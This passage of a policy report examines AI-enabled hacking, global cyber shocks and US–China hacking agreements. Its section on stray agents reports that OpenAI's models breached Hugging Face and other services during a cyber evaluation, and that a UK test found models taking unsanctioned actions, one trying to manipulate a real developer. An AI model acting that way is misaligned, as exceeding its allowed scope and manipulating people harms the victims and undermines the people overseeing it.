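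If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team can in principle run five to ten operations in the time that one used to take. The real gain was probably smaller because the hackers had to check Claude's output, which sometimes included passwords that didn't work or supposed secrets that were public. Anthropic did not explain how it measured the share of the work, and several security researchers complained that it had published too little for anyone else to verify the account.

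A more recent case appears to involve less human help. In early July 2026, suspected China-linked hackers used eight AI agents over four days to break into a Taiwanese government network and steal data. The Financial Times and Security Arsenal's *China-Linked APT Deploys 8 Autonomous AI Agents Against Taiwan Government Network* (2026) relay this account from Dream, an Israeli security company. Dream describes the operation as the first of its kind, but that claim deserves some caution because the company sells protection against such attacks.

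These cases weaken the argument that AI-enabled hacking is a shared threat. If the attributions are right, the Chinese state gained from the attacks. In the first case, the attackers used an American model that Anthropic does not offer in China. American intelligence services probably use AI for similar work, though they don't publish reports about it.

### Criminals and ARTEX

Criminals were already using AI in fairly serious ways in 2025. That August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had sometimes demanded more than $500,000 to keep it private.

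The largest publicly known wave of attacks began a year later and involved ARTEX, a free program that lets AI models carry out most of an intrusion once a person has set the goal. A Chinese developer known as Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 and said it was for authorised security testing. According to an FBI advisory of 13 November, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), various attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in ten sectors worldwide, including banking, energy, healthcare and defence. In some cases they went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. An ARTEX attack on customers of a cloud backup service led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 other customer accounts, but the FBI did not say how many succeeded.

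South Korea's banks are the best-documented victims. Attackers targeted at least nine of them, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Shinhan Bank alone reported that the attacker had exposed the names, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers (Lee, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, 2026). The FBI later put the total at about 67,000 people.

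*Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the American security company CrowdStrike dated the breaches to late September and early October and linked them to a Chinese speaker. The Straits Times adds that CrowdStrike thought a 26-year-old in China might be involved. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, reports that the attacker used Claude as well as ARTEX. The attacker robbed Koreans rather than Americans or Chinese, but used a Chinese program and an American model to do it. If CrowdStrike is right, only the Chinese police can make an arrest.

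Autumn-27 took ARTEX offline on 8 October, but too late to make much difference. Copies, altered versions and a paid edition remain available, and in early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' installations that analysts examined. According to the FBI, this is because DeepSeek's smaller models are cheap and capable enough, and show little sign of safeguards against this use.

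By 5 December the FBI was describing ARTEX as one example of a wider shift to largely automated attacks. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) said that attackers had hit several kinds of critical infrastructure since at least October, including government and law enforcement. CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools against federal, state and local bodies and critical infrastructure (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

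This is good evidence that Americans are being attacked, but poor evidence of how much harm they have suffered. "Numerous" could mean dozens or thousands, and the FBI named no culprits. Its November message on social media warned of "criminals and state actors", so some of the activity may be the work of states rather than ordinary criminals. Not every outage should be counted as part of the harm. An FBI official saw no apparent connection between ARTEX and a run of American outages that month, including trouble at JPMorgan Chase, according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026).

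### Agents that nobody sent

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face had no human attacker. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its own unreleased models had caused the breach while it was testing their cyber abilities, according to *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (PYMNTS, 2026). OpenAI then found that the models had also got into four other public services, according to *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026).

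Most accounts put the number of agents at about 700, but Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, reports at least 1,200. Cross also writes that the agents had been probing the company since 13 May and that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems. The article comes from a small news site, so its numbers are less certain than OpenAI's admission. Whichever figures are right, AI did essentially all of the work, and the incident embarrassed OpenAI without benefiting it.

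The breach was not the only incident of its kind. Later in July, AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts at two of its ranges and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the attempts, or about 8%, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In the worst case, Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a real software developer. Tests like these give models hacking tasks and remove their safeguards, so we can infer little from the 8% about an agent that books flights or reconciles invoices.

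Stray agents endanger both countries in a way that state hackers do not. An agent that goes after whatever seems useful for its task has no particular reason to avoid China. Hugging Face also hosts many of the leading Chinese models, so Chinese companies had something at stake in an accident at an American lab. If hundreds of agents on American servers had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing would have had good reason to suspect the NSA.

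### Victims in China

There is less public evidence of AI-enabled attacks on victims in China than on victims in the United States. One of the clearest cases is small and dates from November 2023, when a company in Hangzhou reported that ransomware had locked its systems and that the attackers wanted about $20,000 in the digital currency Tether. Police arrested four Chinese suspects, who admitted that they had used ChatGPT, an American model, to improve the ransomware, according to Chinese state media.

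There is much more evidence of ordinary hacking. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Centre has repeatedly warned companies about Silver Fox, a family of malicious software that criminals use against Chinese-speaking office workers, especially in finance. In November 2023 the LockBit ransomware gang hit the New York unit of ICBC, China's largest bank, and disrupted its settlement of trades in US government bonds. These cases show that criminals attack Chinese companies, but not that AI made much difference.

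Official Chinese sources say more about foreign governments. After the Asian Winter Games in Harbin in February 2025, the virus centre counted roughly 270,000 attacks from abroad on the event's information systems. In April, police in Harbin put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list, and Chinese technicians said that AI had written some of the attack code. Outsiders can't check much of this. The 270,000 attacks presumably include many automated probes that achieved nothing, and Beijing has political reasons to name the NSA. But Anthropic's report on the Chinese campaign was also hard to check, so it would be inconsistent to accept that report on trust and dismiss the Chinese claims out of hand.

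The record is thin partly because of who publishes what. Companies listed in the United States generally have to tell investors about a serious attack within four business days of deciding that it is material. China's rules, in force since November 2025, require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities within hours, but don't require them to tell the public. American security companies produce much of the published research on hacking, and they have few customers in China. The Chinese government also has more reason to publicise an American attack than a provincial hospital's failure to install security updates.

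The harm may still be unequal. Criminals in China who fear the local police may prefer foreign victims, much as many Russian-speaking gangs avoid targets in Russia. The FBI said that ARTEX's targets were distributed "globally" but did not list the countries, so its advisory doesn't show how the harm was divided. Chinese officials may well have the figures, since companies have to report to them, and their private estimate will matter more to the talks than any foreign estimate.

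### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

If AI mostly helps defenders, each government can protect itself and needs the other less. If it mostly helps attackers, the case for keeping models away from criminals is stronger.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in a 2019 article, *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, that the answer can change as both sides get more capable. A simplified version of their argument, with invented numbers, goes as follows. A program has 100 serious flaws. Attackers and defenders use equally good models, each of which finds any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other. Defenders fix a share *q* of the flaws they find before anyone can exploit them. The number that attackers can use is then

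$$U = 100 \times p \times (1 - qp)$$

| Chance of finding each flaw (*p*) | Usable flaws if defenders fix everything they find | If they fix 80% | If they fix 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25 | 58 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 20 | 60 |

Improving weak models helps attackers, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. With very good models, defenders find nearly everything that attackers do. But the number of flaws attackers can use starts to fall only once *p*, the chance that each side finds a given flaw, passes 1/(2*q*), where *q* is the share of discovered flaws that defenders fix. That threshold is 0.5 if defenders fix everything they find and about 0.63 if they fix 80%. If they fix less than half, every improvement in the models gives attackers more usable flaws.

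Defenders have some advantages. They can start looking for flaws earlier, they have the source code, and they will often find the same flaws as attackers who use similar models. In July 2025, Google said its AI system Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and Google said it was found in time to stop them from using it. In the final of the US government's AI Cyber Challenge the following month, the competing systems fixed about 61% of the planted flaws, at an average cost of about $152 a task.

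The strongest evidence in attackers' favor concerns *q*. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. Many were new, and people had to check each one and write a fix, so the figure will have fallen since. But it shows that a model can find vulnerabilities faster than maintainers can patch them. The FBI also observed that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, such as old supplier portals and staff applications, which are the least likely to be patched.

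Speed probably favours attackers too, at least for now. The FBI noted that ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic, which defenders may notice, but that the attack may be over before they can coordinate a response. It therefore advised companies to let software automatically cut off stolen accounts and isolate affected machines, and have people review the decision later. A large bank can do this, but a small-town water company may not have anyone who knows how.

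Whether AI favours attackers or defenders seems to depend more on the organisation than on the country. A software company that uses a frontier model to check its own code and sends out fixes automatically may soon be safer than it was in 2024. Hospitals, local governments and small suppliers are likely to be less safe for some years, and both countries have many of them.

### Where the interests overlap

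Rival states' interests overlap most on runaway AI agents, because no government wants them. But a country whose company has lost control of one may prefer to keep quiet until it knows how bad the damage is.

Both governments want to protect their banks and hospitals from criminals, even if neither has much reason to chase a gang that robs only foreigners. The burden of prevention also falls unevenly. Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX installations that analysts examined, so tighter safeguards on those models would probably do a lot of good. But most of the documented victims are outside China, so Beijing would be restricting its own companies largely for the benefit of South Koreans and Americans, unless its officials know of Chinese victims whose cases haven't been made public.

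Rival states' interests overlap much less on espionage, since each government wants to keep its own hackers, and AI makes them more valuable by letting a small team cover many more targets. Their interests overlap even less on preparing attacks on infrastructure, which American agencies accuse China of doing in the Volt Typhoon campaign, because the threat is useful only if the other side remains vulnerable.

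Automation gives rival states one modest common interest in state hacking, which is avoiding accidental damage. A government that sends AI agents into a foreign network wants them to steal the files it asked for and then stop. The Hugging Face breach suggests that it can't be sure they will. If an agent disrupted a power company by mistake, the victim would take it for a deliberate attack by a hostile state, and the government responsible would have to explain that it had only meant to spy.

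## Can a cyber incident become a global shock?

A government can ignore a cyber incident that stays inside its rival's borders, so the argument for a shared interest is strongest if neither side can contain the damage, whoever caused it. A few cyber incidents have already harmed many countries at once, which makes them global shocks in the ordinary sense of the term, but none has come close to meeting the UN Secretary-General's stricter definition.

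Damage can spread through software that many organisations run, suppliers that many depend on, and a loss of confidence in banks.

### Common software

Two computers on opposite sides of the world that run the same version of Windows have the same flaws, so an attack that works on one will usually work on the other. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can spread the attack without anyone choosing the next victim.

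In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The agency has never confirmed the theft, but Microsoft's president publicly blamed it for losing the tools. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, but many organisations hadn't installed it. On 12 May a worm called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread around the world, locking people's files and demanding about $300 to unlock them.

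WannaCry reached at least 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts and infected about 1,000 computers at Russia's interior ministry. The Chinese oil company PetroChina had to stop taking card payments at many of its petrol stations. FedEx was among the American victims. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. According to American prosecutors, Russian military intelligence officers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies used to file taxes in Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid couldn't get their files back. It spread using EternalBlue and a second NSA tool. It also stole passwords from the memory of infected computers, which let it into machines that had the patch.

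NotPetya could get into a foreign company through a single computer running M.E.Doc in a Ukrainian office. It spread through internal networks to reach the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and FedEx's European delivery business. It also hit companies in Russia, including the oil producer Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz.

The Carnegie Endowment places both 2017 attacks in a series of cases where one faulty product endangered critical systems worldwide. These two are especially awkward for governments because an American tool ended up disrupting hospitals in Britain, one of America's closest allies, and a Russian attack on Ukraine damaged Russian companies.

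### Dependence on a few suppliers

A supplier can spread a failure without any attacker, as CrowdStrike did on 19 July 2024. Its Falcon program watches for intruders, and runs deep inside Windows so that malicious software can't easily switch it off. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new threats, and one of that day's files made the program look for a 21st item in a list of 20. An ordinary program with this error might only have closed, but because Falcon runs so deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole computer, often again at every restart.

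Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, less than 1% of the total. But CrowdStrike's customers included many airlines, banks and hospitals, so the effects were much larger than that figure suggests. Just Security, an American law and policy site, reports that airlines had trouble for over a week, and blames the world's reliance on fewer, larger technology providers.

Organisations have good reasons to rely on the same supplier, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that ten suppliers each serve a tenth of a country's hospitals, and each has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. Each hospital then has a 10% chance of losing service, but if the failures are independent, the chance that every hospital loses service in the same year is one in ten billion. Now suppose that one better-run supplier, with a 5% chance of failing, replaces all ten. Each hospital's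 risk is halved, but there is now a 5% chance each year that all of them lose service together. A hospital manager would sensibly choose the better supplier, even though a government worried about global shocks might prefer that fewer managers did so.

### Loss of confidence in finance

Banks partly fund the payments they send with the payments they receive. Suppose a bank expects to receive $10 billion today and pay out $9 billion. If hackers disable another bank that was due to send it $3 billion, the first bank will be $2 billion short, although nobody has attacked it. It may then delay its own payments, which leaves other banks short. The economists Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee estimated that if any one of the five most active American banks could not send payments, the effects would reach 38% of the network on average.

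A central bank can stop the disruption from spreading between banks by lending to those that are short of cash, as long as it can tell which ones are sound. An attack that corrupted records would be worse than one that only shut systems down, because for a while nobody would know who owned what, so the central bank could not tell which banks to lend to. Customers might also withdraw money from banks that had not been attacked.

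A ransomware attack on the Chinese state-owned bank ICBC in November 2023 showed on a small scale how a cyber incident can spread through the financial system. ICBC's New York unit settled trades in US government bonds, or Treasuries, for other firms. After LockBit, a mostly Russian-speaking criminal gang, locked some of its systems, the unit had to disconnect them and reportedly sent settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. The unit temporarily owed the American bank BNY Mellon about $9 billion, far more than its own capital, and BNY Mellon had to rely on the parent company in Beijing to put in money to cover the debt. The attack disrupted some trades, but the Treasury market as a whole kept working.

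Financial authorities have since paid more attention to AI's role in this risk. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said AI could affect financial stability by changing the cyber threat and by making firms reliant on a few AI suppliers, among other ways. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, regulators and finance ministries from the G20 countries, raised both concerns that October and found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring them.

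The warnings became more urgent in 2026. In April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of large American banks to discuss the danger from such models. In May, staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) argued that AI made attackers more likely to find and exploit the same weakness at many institutions at once.

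These assessments describe how a crisis could happen but don't estimate its probability. The IMF's earlier evidence is mixed. In 2024 it found that the most extreme losses from cyber incidents had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion, but it had seen no major bank run after a cyberattack, only modest withdrawals from smaller American banks.

### The American outages of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 a Microsoft 365 outage cut off email for millions of people, and over the following week other large American systems failed too. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Microsoft outage reached 74 countries. A July update had left a defect in the gateway servers that handle incoming connections, but it did no noticeable harm for more than three months. Then traffic from Teams, Microsoft's messaging service, moved onto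 the gateway while nearly 14% of its capacity was out of service. In its report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) attributed the missing capacity to planned maintenance and added that North American traffic was at its peak. Redirecting traffic from a server that stops responding normally contains the failure, but here the healthy servers that received the traffic failed in the same way. Within two hours more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

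The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, after a flood of data destabilised 17 of its 22 en route control centres. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports about 12,462 cancelled flights, not all of which the FAA attributes directly to the stop. L3Harris, the network contractor, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The FAA's head told Congress that the cause was a new router on a flawed fibre-optic line, according to AP's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* reports that the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, also cited inadequate monitoring of the network. L3Harris, the FAA's head and Duffy disagree about who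 was at fault, but none of them blames a hacker.

Less is public about the other failures. JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug" for its technical trouble, which delayed online services at several large banks. Apple blamed an internal update, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). The NSA said some of its internal systems had trouble during routine maintenance.

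The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told House lawmakers that, based on what was known so far, these were separate outages linked to maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. International Business Times' *Cyber Experts Mostly Blame Interconnected Systems and AI 'Patching' For Outages* (2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin called the cases "individually unrelated". The published explanations for the Microsoft and FAA failures are detailed enough to make Clayton's finding credible for those two, but for the rest the public mostly has to take the officials' word. The finding also doesn't rule out other attacks during the same period. In *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, Skinner (2026) mentions a separate security incident involving JPMorgan customers' data at around the same time.

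The claim that hurried patching of flaws found by AI contributed to the outages is still conjecture. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report that bank executives and the NSA had privately given members of Congress this explanation. The Sun relied on three unnamed people, and Stanciuc's outlet had not verified the story. Senator Mark Warner publicly suggested much the same but called his view preliminary (IANS, *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far*, 2026). Tangermann's (2026) headline, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, goes well beyond this evidence.

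The idea also doesn't fit the two best-documented failures well. Microsoft's defect had been in place since July, and the FAA's contractor was replacing old copper wiring. It could still be true of the banks, because a hurried patch can easily introduce a bug. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages.

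### How fast defenders have to patch

Organizations face pressure to patch quickly, whatever caused the outages. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc. Each patch also gives attackers a clue about the flaw it fixes, and AI helps them use that clue sooner.

The earlier formula for a defender's head start applies here too. If, for illustration, half of the remaining vulnerable machines get a patch every 30 days and attackers need *t* days after its release to build a working attack, the share still exposed is

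$$E = 0.5^{t/30}$$

| Days needed to build the attack | Share of machines still exposed |
|---|---|
| 90 | 12.5% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 7 | 85% |
| 1 | 98% |

WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch. At this rate of patching, about 26% of machines would still have been exposed. If someone had built the worm within a day of the patch, about 98% would have been exposed. The real figures for 2017 were surely different, because large companies often patch serious flaws within days and some owners never do. The formula also leaves out zero-days, which leave every machine exposed, and attacks like NotPetya that use stolen passwords to get around a patch.

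Organisations would have to patch half of their machines within a day to bring exposure down to 50% against an attack that takes one day to build. That leaves little time for testing. If each patch had a 1 in 10,000 chance of knocking out an important system, independently of the others, installing 170 patches would carry a 1.7% chance of at least one such failure, and installing 1,400 would carry a 13% chance. No organisation needs all of Microsoft's patches, and Microsoft tests them before release, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect. Testing more carefully would lower the risk of an outage but leave machines exposed for longer.

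Companies in many countries install the same updates, so a faulty one could cause a global shock. CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty threat-detection update after 78 minutes, but millions of computers had already crashed.

### Why the damage may stay limited

Most of the disruption in the earlier cases lasted days or weeks.

| Incident | Estimated cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Up to $4 billion | Spread slowed on the first day; English hospitals recovered in about a week |
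| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days; Merck's supply problems lasted months |
| ICBC, 2023 | No public total | Most affected trades settled within days |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4 billion in direct losses for Fortune 500 companies | About 97% of machines were back within a week |

These estimates are rough and don't all measure the same kind of loss. But even NotPetya, the most expensive, cost only about 0.012% of world economic output in 2017. The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020, the first year of COVID-19, which is some 250 times as much. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market that sells cover against cyberattacks, has described a much worse hypothetical case, in which an attack on a major payments system costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years.

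Luck helped contain WannaCry and helped Maersk recover from NotPetya in 2017. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped most of WannaCry's spread by registering a web address he found in its code. He learned only afterwards that the worm shut itself down if the address responded. A power cut had disconnected a Maersk server in Ghana before NotPetya could reach it, and the company used that server to recover the data that controlled access to its network. A better-designed worm would not have had WannaCry's off switch, and AI could help a worm's author spot such mistakes.

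Recovery would probably take longer if an attack damaged the electricity grid. Skinner cites a 2018 American government study that warned a hospital could regain power but still be unable to operate because its water and sewage systems were down. The study found that nobody understood these dependencies well enough to predict how failures would spread. The evidence from actual attacks is less alarming. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, engineers restored power within about six hours, partly by going to substations and working the switches by hand. They might not be able to operate a more automated grid manually.

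An incident also can't spread as far when countries use different software. The CrowdStrike failure caused little trouble in China, where few organisations used the company's products. China and the United States are both reducing their reliance on rivals' technology. A 2022 Chinese directive, Document 79, reportedly told state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027, and the United States banned sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. The further this separation goes, the less a flaw in one country's software threatens the other, which weakens one of the best arguments for cooperation.

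But the separation is far from complete. Many Chinese operating systems are based on Linux, which American companies also use, and the Log4j flaw put companies in both countries at risk. A factory in Guangdong that runs only Chinese software still loses money if its American customers can't pay or an American port can't unload its goods.

Even if a shock would certainly spread, one government might accept it. Take the earlier formula for rivalry, in which *k* measures how hostile a state is, and suppose a cyberattack would cost the state 2 and its rival 5. The state values the result at

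$$V = -2 - k \times (-5) = 5k - 2$$

This is positive whenever *k* is above 0.4, so even a moderately hostile state would prefer the shock to happen. If more of the damage spread back to that state and raised its own loss to 4, it would favour the shock only if *k* was above 0.8. Global reach therefore doesn't by itself create a common interest in prevention, because that interest also depends on how much each side loses.

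Russia's losses from NotPetya were small compared with Ukraine's, and they didn't deter its military intelligence service from further hacking. American prosecutors say that officers from the unit behind NotPetya disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea eight months later. But a government can weigh its own losses against its target's in advance only if it can predict where the damage will spread, and the officers who released NotPetya probably didn't expect it to reach the Russian oil company Rosneft.

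## Have rival states kept bilateral promises about hacking?

Two governments that both want to prevent a shock still have to decide whether to believe each other's promises. The United States made arrangements about hacking with Russia in 2013 and 2021 and with China in 2015. The one with China is the most useful test because it is the only one in which a rival clearly promised to stop a particular kind of hacking. Chinese hacking of American companies fell sharply around that time, but the fall began before the promise, and some of the theft later resumed.

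### The US–Russia lines of 2013

The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three measures that Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced on 17 June 2013. The two countries' computer emergency response teams would send each other technical details of malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory. Officials could make formal inquiries about serious incidents through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which had exchanged notices about weapons since the 1980s and were staffed around the clock. The White House's cybersecurity coordinator got a secure phone line to the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

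The United States and Russia agreed on a hotline to keep a misunderstood cyber incident from turning into a crisis. Neither side promised to stop hacking, and the agreement was not backed by any threat of punishment. According to The Daily Beast's *This Hotline Could Keep the U.S. and Russia From Cyberwar*, American officials worried that relations with Moscow were heading for a breakdown. The talks took several rounds, partly because Russia's idea of cyber security included monitoring private citizens' conversations.

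White House staff tested the phone line every day, but former officials told The Daily Beast that nobody held a real conversation through the new channels until October 2016. Russia's envoy for information security wrote in The Jakarta Post (2019) that the two countries had used the channel "more than once". Both accounts could be true if the envoy was counting routine technical messages.

The best-known use of the link between the nuclear centres came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, when Washington sent Moscow a written message about hacking aimed at the election. In the part quoted by NBC Philadelphia, Washington said that international law, "including the law for armed conflict", applied in cyberspace. According to *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), an intelligence official later called the message "muddled"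 because it drew no clear line and named no consequences.

Accounts of Moscow's reply differ. Michael Daniel, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, told The Daily Beast that Moscow asked for more information after a couple of days and that the exchange ended there. The Senate Intelligence Committee found eight messages, four from each side, only three of them substantive. The Americans sent more technical details, and Moscow denied any connection and said it had suffered some of the same attacks. Oleg Khramov, the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, dated the more detailed American request to early 2017, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Reveals U.S. Appeals for Help in Election Hacking Investigation* (2017). If so, Daniel may have left office before most of the exchange. Russia later offered to publish the messages, but the United States refused, so outsiders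 can't check which account is right.

The episode is weak evidence on whether such a hotline can clear up a misunderstanding, because the Americans weren't confused about who was responsible and had publicly blamed Russia on 7 October. The same day, National Security Adviser Susan Rice handed the Russian ambassador a letter from Obama that threatened serious economic harm. Rice told the Senate committee that Putin replied with "denial and obfuscation" and a reminder that Russia had nuclear weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The “Known Unknowns” of Russian Cyber Signaling* similarly argues that Washington used the hotline to deter Russia rather than to reduce tensions. Investigators found no evidence that hackers changed any votes, but nobody outside Moscow knows whether they had planned to.

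After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States suspended the joint presidential commission, including its new cyber working group, but the phone line remained. Luke Dembosky, the Justice Department's former cyber attaché in Moscow, told The Daily Beast that day-to-day cooperation had almost disappeared and that a hotline would fail without some trust. Russia's envoy agreed, at least, that the people who run a hotline have to talk regularly.

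### What China promised in 2015

American pressure on China over hacking built up over more than two years. In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant traced years of theft from companies to a unit of the Chinese army. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers from that unit, the first time they had accused a foreign government's personnel of hacking for commercial gain. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on hackers and on companies that profited from their work, and by late August newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing to use it against China.

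Xi Jinping was due in Washington in September 2015, and US sanctions would have spoiled the visit. *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations brief by Segal and Laskai, describes how Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate. On 25 September, Xi and Barack Obama promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets or other intellectual property for the commercial benefit of companies, or "knowingly support" anyone who did.

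The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) lists other commitments that got less attention. Each side agreed to answer promptly when the other asked for help with malicious activity, and to investigate cybercrime coming from its own territory. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had answered. The two sides would also set up a hotline for problems with these requests.

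The promise on theft didn't cover spying on governments or stealing a company's secrets for military use. Hackers whom American officials linked to China had recently taken the personnel records of about 22 million people from a US government agency, and a repeat would not have broken the agreement. Obama said at the time that the United States did not spy for commercial gain, according to The American Presidency Project. If that was true, only China had to change its behavior. In return it got a successful state visit and avoided sanctions.

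### What FireEye counted

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) is the main public evidence on whether China kept its word. The company looked at 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It found that they had broken into networks 262 times between early 2013 and May 2016, including 182 times in the United States and 80 times in 25 other countries.

The number of break-ins active each month fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, as Segal and Laskai read FireEye's chart. SC Media's *China cyber incursions drop, but more focused, report* gives the change as more than 60 to fewer than five. Either way, the drop was large, but it started in mid-2014, over a year before the agreement. Activity fell again just before Xi's visit. FireEye thought this might be because China wanted to avoid bad publicity.

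Some hacking continued after the agreement. FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. At one American technology company, hackers gathered data on navigation software into compressed files, probably to steal it. Another group, which had been attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States, kept using the same tools.

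FireEye could see only part of what was happening, mostly on its customers' networks and at companies that hired it after an attack. If it noticed a share *p* of all the break-ins, and counted *C* of them, the real number was

$$N = \frac{C}{p}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that FireEye detected 60% of the break-ins in 2013, so its 60 cases represented 100 actual break-ins. If the hackers then became stealthier and FireEye detected only 30% in 2016, its ten cases would represent about 33, and the actual fall would be two-thirds instead of five-sixths. For stealth to explain the whole fall, FireEye would have to have become six times worse at detecting Chinese hackers in three years. That could be true for a few careful groups, but it is hard to believe for all 72.

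The last few months on the chart are the least reliable, because victims often take a long time to discover a break-in. Mandiant reported that the median time to discovery was 146 days in the cases it investigated in 2015. At that rate, a report published in June 2016 would have missed about half of the break-ins that began in January. The decline in 2014 and early 2015 is more reliable, since FireEye had at least a year to find those cases.

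Better defence probably explains some of the fall too. The median stay Mandiant reported had been 229 days in 2013, and a break-in that ends sooner is counted in fewer months. If hackers had broken into as many networks but stayed 146 days instead of 229, the number of break-ins active at any time would have dropped by about 36%, from 60 to 38. These medians cover all attackers, so they are only a rough guide to Chinese ones, but they leave most of the fall unexplained.

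Other security companies also noticed a change. CrowdStrike saw more Chinese state-backed hacking outside the United States, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story. A researcher at Kaspersky, a Russian company with quite different customers, described a flurry of Chinese spying on Russian government agencies and technology companies. One group seemed to have stopped attacking American energy companies and turned to Russian officials. The hackers were still active, and American companies were attacked less partly because some hackers had moved to targets in other countries.

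### Did the theft resume?

In June 2016 an American official told Reuters that the government wasn't ready to say China was fully complying. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative's office, which was building a case for tariffs, concluded that China had continued to hack American companies. James Lewis disagreed, telling Inside Cybersecurity that "most people" thought the deal was holding. Chris Painter, a former top cyber diplomat at the State Department, also thought it had brought real progress.

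That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the NSA, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. But he also said that the number of attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post. He dated the deterioration to the previous year, according to Bloomberg's *China Violating Cyber Agreement With U.S., NSA Official Says*. His is probably the most useful testimony on either side, because the NSA can see things that private companies can't, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate China's good behaviour while accusing it of cheating.

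Several of the American indictments are weak evidence of whether China kept its promise, because they mainly concern earlier hacking or alleged theft by employees. In October 2018 prosecutors charged Chinese intelligence officers and hackers with stealing aircraft engine designs, but the hacking they described ended in May 2015, before the promise. In November 2018 they charged Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned chipmaker, in a case that was mainly about employees taking an American company's designs. A judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024.

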